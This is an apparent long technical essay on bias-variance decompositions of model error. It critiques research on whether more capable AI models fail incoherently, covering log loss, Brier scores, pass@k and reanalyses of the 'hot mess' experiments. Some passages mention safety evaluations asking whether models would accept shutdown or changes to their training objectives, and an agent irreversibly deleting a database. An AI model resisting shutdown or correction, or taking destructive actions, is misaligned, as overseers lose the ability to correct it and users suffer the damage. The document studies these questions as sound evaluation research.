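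$$D_F(s \,\|\, X) - D_F(c \,\|\, X) = F(s) - F(c) - F'(X)\,(s - c).$$

Now choose $c$ so that its slope equals the average slope at the samples, $F'(c) = \mathbb{E}[F'(X)]$. Averaging over samples turns the right-hand side into $F(s) - F(c) - F'(c)(s-c)$, which is $D_F(s \,\|\, c)$. Therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[D_F(s \,\|\, X)] = \underbrace{D_F(s \,\|\, c)}_{\text{bias}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[D_F(c \,\|\, X)]}_{\text{variance}}.$$

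For squared error, the slope is $2x$, so averaging slopes means averaging the predictions. For KL divergence, the slope for option $k$ is $\ln p_k + 1$, so averaging slopes means averaging logarithms, which leads to the geometric mean. Because probabilities must sum to 1, the slopes only have to match up to a constant shared by all options, and dividing by $Z$ supplies that constant.

The result extends beyond finite lists of options. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification* (2025) contains a version for strictly proper scores in general. It requires only that the set of distributions is convex, the entropy meets a mild continuity condition, and the averages exist.

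An exact split is therefore easy to get, and we can't choose a loss by exactness alone. Each strictly proper loss has its own central prediction and variance share.

### Which losses split exactly

Wood and colleagues, in their 2023 work on ensembles, called the necessary and sufficient conditions for such a split an open research question. Heskes (2025) answers most of it in *Bias-variance decompositions*.

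Heskes calls a decomposition "clean" if the average loss $\ell$ is always the sum of three terms. For every distribution of targets $T$ and independent predictions $Y$,

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(T, Y)] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\ell(T, t^*)]}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{\ell(t^*, y^*)}_{\text{bias}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\ell(y^*, Y)]}_{\text{variance}}.$$

Here $t^*$ minimizes the noise term and $y^*$ minimizes the variance term. All three terms use the same loss, and the variance doesn't depend on the targets.

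The theorem applies to continuous, nonnegative losses that are zero exactly when target and prediction are identical, and whose targets and predictions come from the same set of numbers or vectors. If such a loss has a clean decomposition, it must be a "g-Bregman divergence", which is a Bregman divergence between $g(t)$ and $g(y)$ for some invertible change of variables $g$. The reversed KL divergence is an example, with the logarithm as $g$.

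The proof uses a model with only two possible predictions and shifts both slightly so that the central prediction stays where it is. The bias then can't change, so the average loss and the variance must change by the same amount, whatever the target is. This severely restricts the loss. The part that involves both target and prediction must be a product of a function of the target and a function of the prediction, or a sum of such products. In squared error, that part is $-2ty$.

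The converse needs extra conditions. With suitable convexity, g-Bregman divergences split cleanly as long as the components of a prediction don't have to add up to a fixed total, but probabilities must add up to 1. Heskes shows that ordinary and reversed Bregman divergences can still split cleanly under this constraint, but the alpha-divergences, a family that lies between KL divergence and its reverse, do not. So for probability forecasts, the theorem limits which losses can split cleanly but doesn't guarantee that every g-Bregman divergence does.

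Heskes derives from the theorem that the only symmetric losses with a clean split are squared distances, possibly after a change of variables. Squared distances violate the triangle inequality. For example, the squared distance from 0 to 2 is 4, but the squared distances from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2 add up to only 2. Both 0/1 loss and absolute error obey the inequality, so Heskes concludes that neither can split cleanly.

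The theorem assumes a continuous loss, so it does not cover 0/1 loss, which jumps from 0 to 1. But James's comparison of two models with the same most common answer leads to the same conclusion without that assumption.

The comparison requires the central prediction to be an answer. Kohavi and Wolpert's terms add up because their central prediction is a list of frequencies, such as 30%, 60% and 10%, which the model could not have given as an answer.

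Heskes also discusses cases where targets and predictions come from different sets. Some two-option classifiers output a score whose sign gives the answer and whose size expresses confidence. In *Bias-Variance Decompositions for Margin Losses*, Wood, Mu and Brown (2022) prove that a smooth, convex loss for such scores has an exact split around the average score if and only if its slopes at $v$ and $-v$ add up to the same constant for every $v$. The exponential loss used in AdaBoost, a method for combining weak classifiers, does not meet this condition.

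The logistic loss, which is log loss written in terms of the log odds $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, passes this test. It also offers a quick check on the earlier example. Forecasts of 0.9 and 0.5 have log odds of 2.197 and 0, which average to 1.099, or a probability of 0.75.

Heskes notes that the losses that split cleanly are sensitive to outliers, and that the result appears to exclude more robust losses. A few extreme samples can therefore greatly affect the variance share, as the change from 0.9 to 0.99 did in the table.

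### Separating the sources of variance

Samples can differ for several reasons. In Hägele and colleagues' exam tests, both the worked examples before the question and the random draw of tokens vary. For squared error, the law of total variance separates such sources. Total variance is the average variance within each group plus the variance of the group means.

The law holds for all Bregman divergences, but only with the mean that Adlam, Gupta and colleagues (2022) call the "dual mean" in *Understanding the bias-variance tradeoff of Bregman divergences*. This is the central prediction from the general proof, calculated by converting the predictions to slopes, averaging the slopes and converting back. For log loss, it is the normalised geometric mean.

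Suppose a model answers a two-option question under two wordings. With the first wording, it assigns the right option a probability of 0.9 or 0.5, equally often. With the second, it assigns 0.5 or 0.1, also equally often. The dual means are 0.75 and 0.25, and the overall dual mean is 0.5. Under log loss, the variance is 0.1116 within each wording and 0.1438 between the wordings, which add up to the total variance of 0.2554. With arithmetic means of 0.7 and 0.3, the variances would be 0.118 within and 0.087 between, which add up to only 0.205.

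If we test only one wording, the variance between wordings is counted as bias. Adlam and colleagues prove that holding a source of randomness fixed overestimates the bias and underestimates the variance by the same amount, which is the variance between groups (here, wordings). In this example, the total bias is 0.693, but the average bias measured with one wording at a time is 0.837. The variance share falls from 0.27 to 0.12, though the model and its average error are unchanged.

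Squared error has this property as well, which is why the misprinted treaty date counts as bias when we resample only one trained model.

Gupta, Smith and colleagues (2022) measured this effect for image classifiers in *Ensembling over Classifiers*. They split the CIFAR-10 image dataset into separate training sets to compute the true bias and variance across them. Estimates from a single training set were too high for bias and too low for variance. Bootstrapping, which imitates new training sets by drawing repeatedly from the existing one, came much closer but still erred in the same direction.

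### How averaging can change the bias

Under squared error, averaging samples doesn't change the bias, so bias is the part of the error that repetition can't remove. Under log loss, averaging probabilities in the ordinary way can reduce the bias.

The earlier model gives the right option a probability of 0.9 or 0.5. If we replace each sample with the average of two independent ones, the forecast is 0.9 a quarter of the time, 0.5 a quarter of the time and 0.7 half the time. The normalised geometric mean falls from 0.75 to 0.726. The variance falls from 0.11 to 0.06, but the bias rises from 0.29 to 0.32. The total log loss still falls, from 0.40 to 0.38.

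If the other option had been right, the bias would have fallen instead, from 1.39 to 1.29. Averaging moves the centre away from the confident forecast of 0.9 and towards the arithmetic mean of 0.7, which raises the bias if the confident forecast favoured the right option and lowers it otherwise. Adlam and colleagues use a similar pair of forecasts, 0.8 and 0.6, to prove that ordinary averaging can move the bias in either direction.

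They also show how to recover the behaviour of squared error by averaging in the "dual space", which for log loss means averaging the logarithms of the probabilities and rescaling the result to sum to 1. In the example, samples of 0.9 and 0.5 then combine to 0.75. The central prediction stays at 0.75 and the bias at 0.29, while the variance halves. Dual averaging never increases the variance for any Bregman divergence. Ordinary averaging is guaranteed not to increase it only if the divergence is jointly convex in its two arguments, as squared error and KL divergence are.

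Keeping the bias constant isn't always desirable. Gupta and colleagues tested dual and ordinary averaging on CIFAR-10 and the harder CIFAR-100, combining neural networks that differed only in their random starting point. Both methods reduced variance by similar amounts. Dual averaging left the bias essentially unchanged, as expected from the theory, but ordinary averaging lowered it and so achieved a lower total log loss. Gupta and colleagues suggest that this unexpected reduction in bias may partly explain why combining classifiers works so well. For a language model scored with log loss, then, ordinary averaging of the model's forecasts may also reduce some of the error counted as bias in the decomposition.

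## What the variance share measures on sampled answers

The Brier score and log loss both split exactly into bias and variance, so each gives a well-defined variance share. The argument about goals starts from the premise that this share describes how a model's failures spread over repeated runs. When a grader marks answers only as right or wrong, algebra shows that the premise is true, but that the share also depends heavily on how often the model succeeds.

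### The chance that a retry succeeds

Take an item that a model either passes or fails, such as a program that must pass a test. Count a pass as 1 and a failure as 0, so the target is 1. If the model's pass rate on the item is $p$, the mean of its samples is also $p$, and squared error gives

$$\text{error} = 1-p, \qquad \text{bias} = (1-p)^2, \qquad \text{variance} = p(1-p).$$

For a single item, variance divided by error is $p$, so the variance share equals the pass rate. A model that passes one item 90% of the time and another 10% of the time has a variance of 0.09 on both, but its variance shares are 0.9 and 0.1.

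For a set of items with pass rates $p_i$, the share is

$$\text{variance share} = \frac{\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)}{\sum_i (1-p_i)}.$$

The variance share is also the probability that the model succeeds on a second run of a randomly chosen item, given that it failed on the first.

The share is therefore closely related to pass@k, a common measure of coding models and agents. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ independent attempts at a task succeeds. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, describe it as a test of whether retries can rescue a task. A second attempt adds $p(1-p)$ to the chance of success on an item, so

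$$\text{variance share} = \frac{\text{pass@2} - \text{pass@1}}{1 - \text{pass@1}}.$$

In one of their examples, an agent succeeds 20% of the time on three quarters of the tasks and 80% of the time on the rest. Pass@1 is 0.35 and pass@2 is 0.51, so the variance share is $(0.51 - 0.35)/(1 - 0.35) = 0.16/0.65 \approx 0.25$. A second attempt would turn about a quarter of the failures into successes.

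The identity applies to Hägele and colleagues' results on SWE-bench, where they use squared error to score which unit tests a model's code passes. The share there is the chance that a fresh run passes a unit test that another run failed, with equal weight for each task. The fresh run can pass that test and still fail the task. For example, if every run fails exactly one of two tests, chosen at random, the share is 0.5, but the model never completes the task.

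### How the share depends on accuracy

Write $m$ for the average pass rate over the set and $t$ for the variance of the pass rates between items. The average of $p_i^2$ is $m^2 + t$, so

$$\text{variance share} = \frac{m - m^2 - t}{1-m} = m - \frac{t}{1-m}.$$

If all items have the same pass rate, $t$ is 0 and the variance share equals $m$. If the model always passes some items and always fails the others, $t$ reaches its maximum of $m(1-m)$ and the share is 0. So the share cannot exceed the average pass rate. If a model passes 20% of the items on average, at least 80% of its error counts as bias, however erratic its answers are.

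Two models with the same accuracy can have very different variance shares. Suppose both are right 95% of the time. One has a 95% chance of passing each item, so a retry after a failure succeeds 95% of the time and the share is 0.95. The other always fails the same 5% of items, so a retry never helps and the share is 0.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, draw the same contrast for agents that succeed 60% of the time. They consider an agent that always succeeds on a fixed subset of tasks much easier to manage than one that might fail on any task. But their measure of outcome consistency is the average of $(2p_i - 1)^2$, which equals 1 minus four times the average variance, and they don't divide that variance by the error.

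That changes the ranking of models with different accuracy. The model that passes each item 95% of the time has an outcome consistency of 0.81 and a variance share of 0.95. A model that passes each item half the time has an outcome consistency of 0, the lowest possible, and a variance share of 0.5. The second model's outcomes are less predictable, but its variance share is lower because its failures are more likely to recur when the same item is sampled again.

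The share also depends on which items are in the test. Items that a model always passes contribute no error, so adding them leaves the share unchanged, but adding items that it always fails lowers the share. If we double the test for the model with a pass rate of 0.95 by adding impossible items, its share falls from 0.95 to $0.0475/1.05 \approx 0.05$, even though it behaves as before on the original items.

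### Improvement can raise the share

On a hypothetical ten-item test, a model passes each of six items with probability 0.8 and always fails the other four. Its total variance is 0.96 and its total error is 5.2, so the variance share is 0.18. If it learns to solve the four hard items every time, the error falls to 1.2 and the share rises to 0.8, although its answers to the other six items vary as much as before. If it instead becomes perfect on those six and still fails the four, the share falls to 0.

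There is a general rule for small improvements. Raising the pass rate of item $i$ by a small amount $\epsilon$ changes the total variance by $(1-2p_i)\epsilon$ and reduces the total error by $\epsilon$. If $S$ is the current share, the share rises whenever

$$p_i < \frac{1+S}{2}.$$

A small improvement on any item that the model fails more than half the time raises the variance share, but improvement on items that it already passes most of the time can lower the share.

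Training can improve performance on items of either type. Milletarì and Kundu compared the language model Qwen-3.8-27b before and after reinforcement fine-tuning on business tasks. In the banking scenario, the average pass rate rose from 0.479 to 0.624. But when they allowed 20 attempts per task, the two versions solved almost the same proportion of tasks across the scenarios. They conclude that the training mainly increased success on tasks that the model could already solve sometimes. How such training affects the variance share depends on how many of those tasks had pass rates above the threshold.

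Results on GAIA, a set of questions that require web browsing and other tools, show how far measures of consistency can diverge. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran two OpenAI models 64 times on each of the 26 questions at GAIA's hardest level. They report the intraclass correlation (ICC), the fraction of variation in outcomes that comes from differences between questions. For pass-or-fail items, the ICC is $t/(m(1-m))$, so the variance share equals $m(1 - \text{ICC})$. The last two rows of this table are approximate values calculated from the accuracy and ICC they report.

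| Measure | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 6.6% | 44.2% |
| ICC | 0.304 | 0.629 |
| Variance share | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.83 | 0.63 |

Mustahsan and colleagues read GPT-5's higher ICC as a sign that it is more consistent as well as more accurate than GPT-4o. But the variance share more than triples from GPT-4o to GPT-5, which makes GPT-5's errors more incoherent in Hägele and colleagues' terms. Outcome consistency is also higher for GPT-4o, mainly because it fails most of these questions nearly every time.

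The variance share depends on accuracy in the same way in the example that Sohl-Dickstein answered in the discussion of *Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case*, where a model has a bias of $10^{-6}$ and a variance of $10^{-3}$. A model that passes each item 99.9% of the time would have almost exactly these values, since $0.001^2 = 10^{-6}$ and $0.999 \times 0.001 \approx 10^{-3}$. Its variance share is 0.999 because its rare failures almost never repeat.

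After the criticism, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues revised the blog post about their paper to specify that they measure the share of error due to variance, which is separate from both the change in total error and the consistency of successful runs. They also note in the paper that this share can rise because bias falls or because variance rises.

### Letters scored by log loss

Hägele and colleagues' main results for multiple-choice answers use log loss, which requires a different calculation. When each sample is a single letter, they write it as a one-hot vector, with 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others. They then add $\delta = 10^{-12}$ to every entry and rescale. This gives the chosen option a probability of almost 1 and each of the others about $10^{-12}$.

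A right answer therefore has a log loss of about 0, and a wrong answer has a loss of $L = -\ln 10^{-12} \approx 27.6$. If $p_{\text{right}}$ is the fraction of samples that give the right answer, the average error is $L(1-p_{\text{right}})$.

The central prediction is the normalised geometric mean. For an option that appears in a fraction $p_k$ of the samples, the average logarithm is about $-L(1-p_k)$, so the geometric mean is

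$$G_k \approx e^{-L(1-p_k)} = 10^{-12(1-p_k)}.$$

Small differences in frequency become enormous here. An option with 40% of the samples gets about 16 times the weight of an option with 30%, and an option with 60% gets about 4,000 times the weight of one with 30%. Unless two options are nearly tied, the most common answer takes practically all the probability. The sum $Z$ of the geometric means is then about $10^{-12(1-p_{\text{top}})}$, where $p_{\text{top}}$ is the fraction of samples that give the most common answer. The variance is $-\ln Z$, and the bias is what remains of the error:

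$$\text{error} \approx L(1-p_{\text{right}}), \qquad \text{bias} \approx L(p_{\text{top}} - p_{\text{right}}), \qquad \text{variance} \approx L(1-p_{\text{top}}).$$

Graham and colleagues give these formulas in an appendix and report that they closely track the output of the original code on letter answers. For one question, $L$ cancels and the variance share is

$$\frac{1-p_{\text{top}}}{1-p_{\text{right}}}.$$

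If the most common answer is right, the share's numerator and denominator are equal, so the share is about 1 whether the model gives that answer in 51% of samples or in 99%. On question 1 from the comparison of definitions for 0/1 loss, the model gives the right answer A in 60% of samples, so the share is about 1. On question 2, it gives A in 30% and the wrong answer B in 60%, so the share is $0.4/0.7 \approx 0.57$.

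Dividing the formulas by $L$ gives another decomposition of the error rate. Its variance is the chance that a sample differs from the most common answer, as in Domingos's definition. Its bias depends on how much less often the model gives the right answer than the most common one, so it is only 0.3 on question 2, even though the most common answer there is wrong.

### When log loss and the Brier score disagree

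The Brier score treats letter answers more gradually. Its terms are twice Kohavi and Wolpert's, so its variance is $1 - \sum_k p_k^2$, the chance that two samples disagree, and its error is twice the error rate. The share is therefore

$$\frac{1-\sum_k p_k^2}{2(1-p_{\text{right}})}.$$

With only two possible answers, this share again equals the pass rate. With more answers, it equals the chance that a retry is right plus half the chance that a retry after a wrong answer gives a different wrong answer. On question 1, the two terms are 0.6 and 0.075, so the share is 0.675. On question 2, the share is 0.386.

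Graham and colleagues made up four sets of nine votes on a three-option question and scored them with Hägele and colleagues' released code. The table adds the Brier shares and compares these cases with four others. The right answer comes first in each row.

| Frequencies of the answers | Chance that a retry is right | Brier share | Log-loss share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 30%, 10% (question 1) | 0.60 | 0.675 | 1.00 |
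| 30%, 60%, 10% (question 2) | 0.30 | 0.386 | 0.57 |
| 8, 1 and 0 of 9 votes | 0.89 | 0.89 | 1.000 |
| 1, 8 and 0 of 9 votes | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.125 |
| 4, 3 and 2 of 9 votes | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.997 |
| 3, 3 and 3 of 9 votes | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.940 |
| 0%, and a third for each of three wrong answers | 0 | 0.33 | 0.63 |
| 38%, 62% | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.61 |

A model that is right eight times out of nine gets the maximum log-loss share, while a model that gives the same wrong answer eight times out of nine gets only 0.125. Graham and colleagues also find it odd that a model with a slight tendency towards the right answer has a higher share than one that answers at random. The Brier share is less extreme but ranks both pairs in the same order.

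The simplified formulas are inaccurate for the three-way tie, where they would give a share of 1. No single answer dominates the geometric mean, so the central prediction gives each option a third of the probability. The bias is then $\ln 3 \approx 1.1$ out of a total error of 18.4, which gives a share of 0.940. This correction depends on the arbitrary constant $\delta$. With $\delta = 10^{-3}$, the same votes would give a share of about 0.76.

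In the last two rows, the two losses rank the questions in opposite order. On one question, the model never chooses the right answer, and its samples are spread evenly over three wrong answers. On the other, 38% of the samples give the right answer and the rest all give the same wrong answer. Under log loss, the variance share is higher for the question with three wrong answers (0.63 against 0.61), but under the Brier score it is higher for the other question (0.38 against 0.33). So the choice of loss can change even which question's failures count as more variance-dominated.

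A high variance share also doesn't mean that retrying will help. Hägele and colleagues remark that resampling often fixes the failures they observe. But on the question that the model gets wrong every time, variance still makes up 63% of the error under log loss, because the model doesn't settle on a particular wrong answer.

### Stated probabilities and unreadable answers

The simplified formulas apply to multiple-choice runs in which each sample is a letter, including the comparisons of model sizes within the open-weight Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. They do not apply directly to Hägele and colleagues' main exam results for the commercial models Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, where the models stated a probability for each option. A forecast of 0.7 for the right option has a log loss of only 0.36, and the geometric mean of the forecasts can spread probability over several options.

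The constant can still matter if a model states a probability of exactly 0. Suppose 29 of 30 samples on a two-option question give the right option a probability of 0.9, and the other gives it 0.01. The log-loss share is 0.49. If that one sample gives 0 instead, its loss rises from 4.6 to 27.6 and the share rises to 0.74. The Brier share is then about 0.61, so one odd sample can dominate that measure too.

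Unreadable answers cause a different problem. When Gemma 3 or Llama 3 failed to produce an answer the software could read, Hägele and colleagues recorded equal probabilities for all options. With four options, such an answer gets a log loss of 1.39, only a twentieth of the 27.6 for a wrong letter. Its Brier score is 0.75, more than a third of the 2 for a wrong letter. Hägele and colleagues mention these answers as a reason for slight differences between the two measures.

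Even so, for the commercial models on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the variance share rises with the length of the model's reasoning under both log loss and the Brier score. Asking for answer letters instead of probabilities gives similar results. This is good evidence that the rise isn't specific to one loss, but weaker evidence about what the share means, because under both losses it is a measure of scatter divided by a measure of error.

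### Re-measuring the original data

Graham and colleagues went back to the raw answers and calculated four ordinary measures of inconsistency:

- the entropy of the answers, which is 0 if every sample gives the same answer and grows as the answers spread out
- self-disagreement, or how often two samples of the same question differ
- the flip rate, or how often a sample differs from the model's most common answer
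- the lapse rate, or how often the model gets a question wrong that it usually gets right

Only the lapse rate uses the correct answers. The researchers compared the smallest and largest models in the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families on the hardest fifth of the questions in MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. They measured difficulty as Hägele and colleagues did, by the length of the largest model's reasoning. The variance share was higher for the largest model than for the smallest in Qwen3 and Gemma 3. All four alternative measures were lower for the largest model in every family. The same was true on GPQA, for both the full set and its hardest fifth.

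These findings are compatible. For letter answers, the log-loss share of a set of questions is approximately the flip rate divided by the error rate, and the Brier share is self-disagreement divided by twice the error rate. If the flip rate falls from 0.30 to 0.20 and the error rate falls from 0.60 to 0.25 in a larger model, its answers are more consistent, but its log-loss share rises from 0.5 to 0.8. The re-analysis therefore undermines the claim that larger models answer hard questions less consistently, but it doesn't settle whether inconsistency accounts for a growing share of the remaining errors.

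Dividing by the error is still useful because entropy, self-disagreement and the flip rate all approach 0 as accuracy approaches 100%. They may fall in larger models simply because those models are right more often. Measuring how often a model's wrong answers match one another would address the question about failures more directly.

Graham and colleagues argue that rising accuracy alone can raise the variance share. Questions that a model always gets wrong in the same way add to the error but not to the variance, so the share rises when a stronger model solves them. However, Hägele and colleagues found that the share falls with model size on easy MMLU questions, even though larger models are more accurate there too. Explaining either trend requires knowing which errors the larger models stopped making.

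Larger models also don't look more consistent on every measure that ignores the error rate. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on GAIA and on simulated customer-service tasks, with five runs per task. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones on a score that combines outcomes, the sequence of actions and resource use. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they know more ways to solve a task. The scoring may also contribute. A weak model may fail an agent task every time, which a pass-or-fail measure counts as perfect consistency, whereas on a multiple-choice exam it may guess, scattering its answers across the options.

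## What the language model experiments found

### The 2023 essay and its survey

The experiments grew out of the hypothesis, proposed in Sohl-Dickstein's 2023 essay *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. Common arguments about AI risk assume that a very intelligent machine would also be "supercoherent", meaning it would pursue one well-defined goal more consistently than any person or institution does. Sohl-Dickstein doubted this because humans, who seem to be the most intelligent animals, constantly undermine their own plans.

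Sohl-Dickstein tested the hypothesis by asking 14 scientists, mostly with backgrounds in neuroscience and machine learning, for their judgement, without telling them what the hypothesis was. Four of them listed a total of 60 machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human institutions. Five then sorted these entities by intelligence, and six others sorted them by coherence. One person both listed entities and sorted them.

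Within each category, entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. The raters mostly agreed about intelligence but differed widely about coherence, and Sohl-Dickstein called the survey a pilot with suggestive results.

The wording of the question may explain the disagreement. It covered how well a single fixed utility function (a numerical ranking of outcomes) explains the entity's behaviour, how well the behaviour fits a consistent set of goals, and how far the entity is from being "a hot mess of self-undermining behavior". In the discussion of *Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case*, commenters pointed out that these are different qualities. An agent can pursue many complicated goals without sabotaging itself, and someone who keeps making and abandoning the same resolution may be pursuing one simple goal badly.

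*The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* classes a thermostat as unintelligent but supercoherent. A commenter objected that a thermostat only seems to pursue a goal in the narrow range of conditions it is suited to. Sohl-Dickstein also admitted that raters may understand fewer of an intelligent animal's actions and mistake the ones they don't understand for incoherence.

Even if a system does become less coherent, it may not become less effective. The essay treats effective capability as roughly total capability times the fraction that the system applies coherently. If total capability rises from 100 to 1,000 while the fraction falls from 0.5 to 0.2, effective capability rises from 50 to 200.

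The survey didn't measure anything like a variance share, because nobody compared repeated attempts at the same task. Hägele and colleagues nevertheless invert the survey's coherence ranks and present them as "error-incoherence", next to their measurements on AI models.

### How the experiments worked

The commercial models were Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, all of which can write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. The experiments differed in what they repeated and in what counted as success:

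| Experiment | Repeats | Target |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA and MMLU exam questions | At least 30 samples per question, from 10 random sets of worked examples with 3 samples each | The correct option |
| SWE-bench Verified | 30 runs on each of 500 software tasks | Code that passes every unit test |
| Safety questions with options | 30 samples per question | The option labelled as aligned |
| Open-ended safety questions | 30 samples per question | None |
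| Synthetic optimiser | One run from each of 4,096 starting points | The minimum of a function |

For MMLU, Hägele and colleagues used only 100 questions per subject, 5,700 in all. To check whether 30 samples per question were enough, they drew 100 answers from o3-mini for each GPQA question and recalculated bias and variance from smaller subsets. The averages over all questions settled at around 30 samples, but the researchers warn that estimates for individual questions may not, so the bias and variance shares are more reliable for large groups of questions than for single ones.

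### Longer reasoning goes with a higher share

For each model, Hägele and colleagues sorted the exam questions by the average length of the model's reasoning, divided them into equal groups and calculated the variance share of each group. On GPQA, the share rose with reasoning length for every model. The share and its slope were nearly the same across all sizes of the open-weight Qwen3 models, even though the larger models were more accurate.

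On SWE-bench, the share again rose with the number of actions an agent took for all three commercial models. It was highest overall for o4-mini, though it rose slowly. For o3-mini, it was lowest on short tasks but rose fastest. Counting output tokens or reasoning tokens instead of actions gave similar trends.

The agents could exchange at most 250 messages and had one hour per task. If a run reached either limit, the researchers scored it as if the agent had changed nothing. A task therefore counts as a consistent failure if every run reaches a limit, but when only some runs do, this rule can add variance and may account for some of the scatter on long tasks.

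The safety questions asked, for example, whether a model would accept being shut down or having its training objectives changed. When the questions came with answer options, the results were noisier, but the share again grew with reasoning length. The published plots leave out question sets without a noticeable trend, so they can't show how common the pattern is.

For the open-ended versions, Hägele and colleagues used an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists. They measured the variance of these lists across the 30 answers and found that answers usually varied more after longer reasoning. But without a target answer, they could not calculate bias, or the share of error due to variance. The result therefore doesn't show that a growing fraction of the errors is inconsistent.

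### Is length just a sign of difficulty?

Models reason longer on harder questions, and their accuracy falls as the reasoning gets longer. One commenter on *Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case* therefore called the main result trivial. The commenter argued that harder tasks cause more mistakes but give no reason to expect more consistent misalignment, so variance must account for a larger share of the error.

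This argument assumes that mistakes are inconsistent, but the experiment was meant to find out whether they are. If a model fails the same hard tests every time and always passes the rest, the variance share of its error is 0 however many tests it fails. For pass-or-fail tests, the highest possible share is the average pass rate, so greater difficulty lowers that maximum.

Variance's share of the error can rise without passing one half, and under pass-or-fail scoring that limit keeps it below one half if the model fails more than half the time. A rising share is therefore not enough to call errors "variance dominated on long tasks", as Hägele and colleagues do in the blog post about the paper.

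Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that sorting by length also sorts by difficulty, and they ran a second analysis comparing a model's attempts at the same question or task. They split the samples for each GPQA question at the median reasoning length, and the runs for each SWE-bench task by number of actions. On both benchmarks, variance made up a substantially higher share of the error in the longer half, while average accuracy differed little between the halves.

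This is better evidence than the first analysis because both halves contain the same questions. But equal average accuracy doesn't mean equal accuracy on each question. Suppose the short runs answer one question correctly 90% of the time and another 10%, while the long runs answer them correctly 70% and 30% of the time. Average accuracy is 50% in both halves, but variance's share of the error rises from 0.18 to 0.42.

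This pattern could arise if the model departs from its usual approach in long runs, which hurts on easy questions and helps on hard ones. The researchers sorted the runs after the fact, so unusual length may be a symptom of an unusual run rather than the cause of its outcome.

Another critic on LessWrong suggested an explanation based on the questions rather than the model. For many questions, a short plausible argument can support only one or two of the options, while a long one can support more of them. Any system that reasons at length would then give more varied answers. Reasoning length could still predict inconsistent errors on similar questions, but the case that AI models generally become incoherent as they think would be weaker.

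### Setting the reasoning budget, and averaging answers

In one experiment, Hägele and colleagues varied how much the commercial models could reason, using settings such as low, medium and high for o3-mini and o4-mini, or 1,024 to about 16,000 tokens for Sonnet 4. On GPQA, allowing more reasoning improved accuracy and slightly lowered the variance share for every model except Sonnet 4. The effect was much smaller than the difference between naturally long and short runs.

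So the share tends to rise when a model happens to reason longer, but not when users give it a larger reasoning budget. This counts against the idea that extra reasoning by itself makes errors inconsistent. It also doesn't fit well with the suggestion that long arguments make more answers defensible, unless the larger budget improves the model's checking enough to compensate.

Hägele and colleagues favour better checking as the explanation. Companies don't publish how their budgets work, so the researchers looked for signs of self-correction in Qwen3's reasoning by counting how often the word "Wait" appeared relative to the reasoning's length. This frequency had no clear relation to the share on GPQA, but a higher frequency went with a higher share on MMLU. They suggest that the MMLU result might reflect excessive self-doubt, and the better-checking explanation remains unconfirmed.

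Averaging answers lowers variance's share of the error much more. For each GPQA question, the researchers drew 320 samples from o4-mini, averaged the stated probabilities within 10 non-overlapping groups of up to 32 samples, and compared the groups. Under the Brier score, variance fell in inverse proportion to group size and bias stayed the same, as the squared-error identity requires. If bias and variance start equal, averaging 32 answers reduces variance's share from 0.5 to about 0.03.

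Under log loss, the bias also fell slightly. Hägele and colleagues attribute this to the tiny constant they add to each probability. But Adlam and colleagues proved that ordinary averaging can change the bias under log loss even without that constant.

Averaging is easy for exam answers but difficult for actions, because an agent that has deleted a database usually can't restore the earlier state and try 31 more times. Hägele and colleagues expect other forms of error correction to lower the share too, but they tested only averaging.

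### Model size

The findings on model size are mixed. Hägele and colleagues compared Qwen3 models, which share a basic architecture and have up to 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They grouped questions by how long the largest model reasoned about them. Accuracy improved with size in every group, fastest on the hardest questions. The variance share fell with size on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest, a trend they describe as noisy.

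Bias fell with model size at a similar rate in all question groups, but variance fell much more slowly on harder questions. On the hardest MMLU questions, variance fell more slowly than bias, so its share of the error increased.

Choosing the hard questions by how long the 32-billion-parameter model reasoned about them may exaggerate this. If a model reasons longer where it is less certain, the questions chosen will tend to be ones that this particular model answers inconsistently. Reasoning lengths correlate across the Qwen3 sizes, which limits the problem, but using a reference model from another family would avoid it.

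Gemma 3 and Llama 3 gave broadly similar results. The share of error due to variance on the hardest questions tended to rise with model size, except for Llama 3 on MMLU. In Graham and colleagues' re-analysis, however, the largest model in each family gave more consistent answers than the smallest by four ordinary measures.

The paper's abstract says that the effect of size depends on the experiment, but emphasizes that larger models are more incoherent "in several settings". *Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case* calls this emphasis selective, because incoherence stayed level or fell with size in most experiments. For Gemma 3, it fell in four of the five groups of questions and rose slightly in the hardest. The critic first wrote that coherence increased with size in "almost every" experiment, and later corrected this as an overstatement.

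Sohl-Dickstein replied that the balance depends on how one weighs the experiments. Two of the three settings in the paper's summary figure showed a robust positive relation between intelligence and error incoherence. But those two are the human survey and the synthetic optimiser, neither of which involves repeated samples from a language model. The third setting, Qwen3 on MMLU, does involve repeated samples, and its results are mixed.

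### The synthetic optimiser

For the synthetic task, Hägele and colleagues trained small transformers, the kind of neural network used in language models, to imitate a program that searches for the minimum of

$$f(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}(x-b)^\top A\,(x-b).$$

This function is a four-dimensional bowl with its lowest point at $b$. The matrix $A$ sets the bowl's shape, and the bowl's curvature is 50 times greater in the steepest direction than in the shallowest. The program moved downhill from random starting points in steps of length 0.005, producing 20,000 paths of 4,096 steps. The transformers learned to predict each step as a string of digits.

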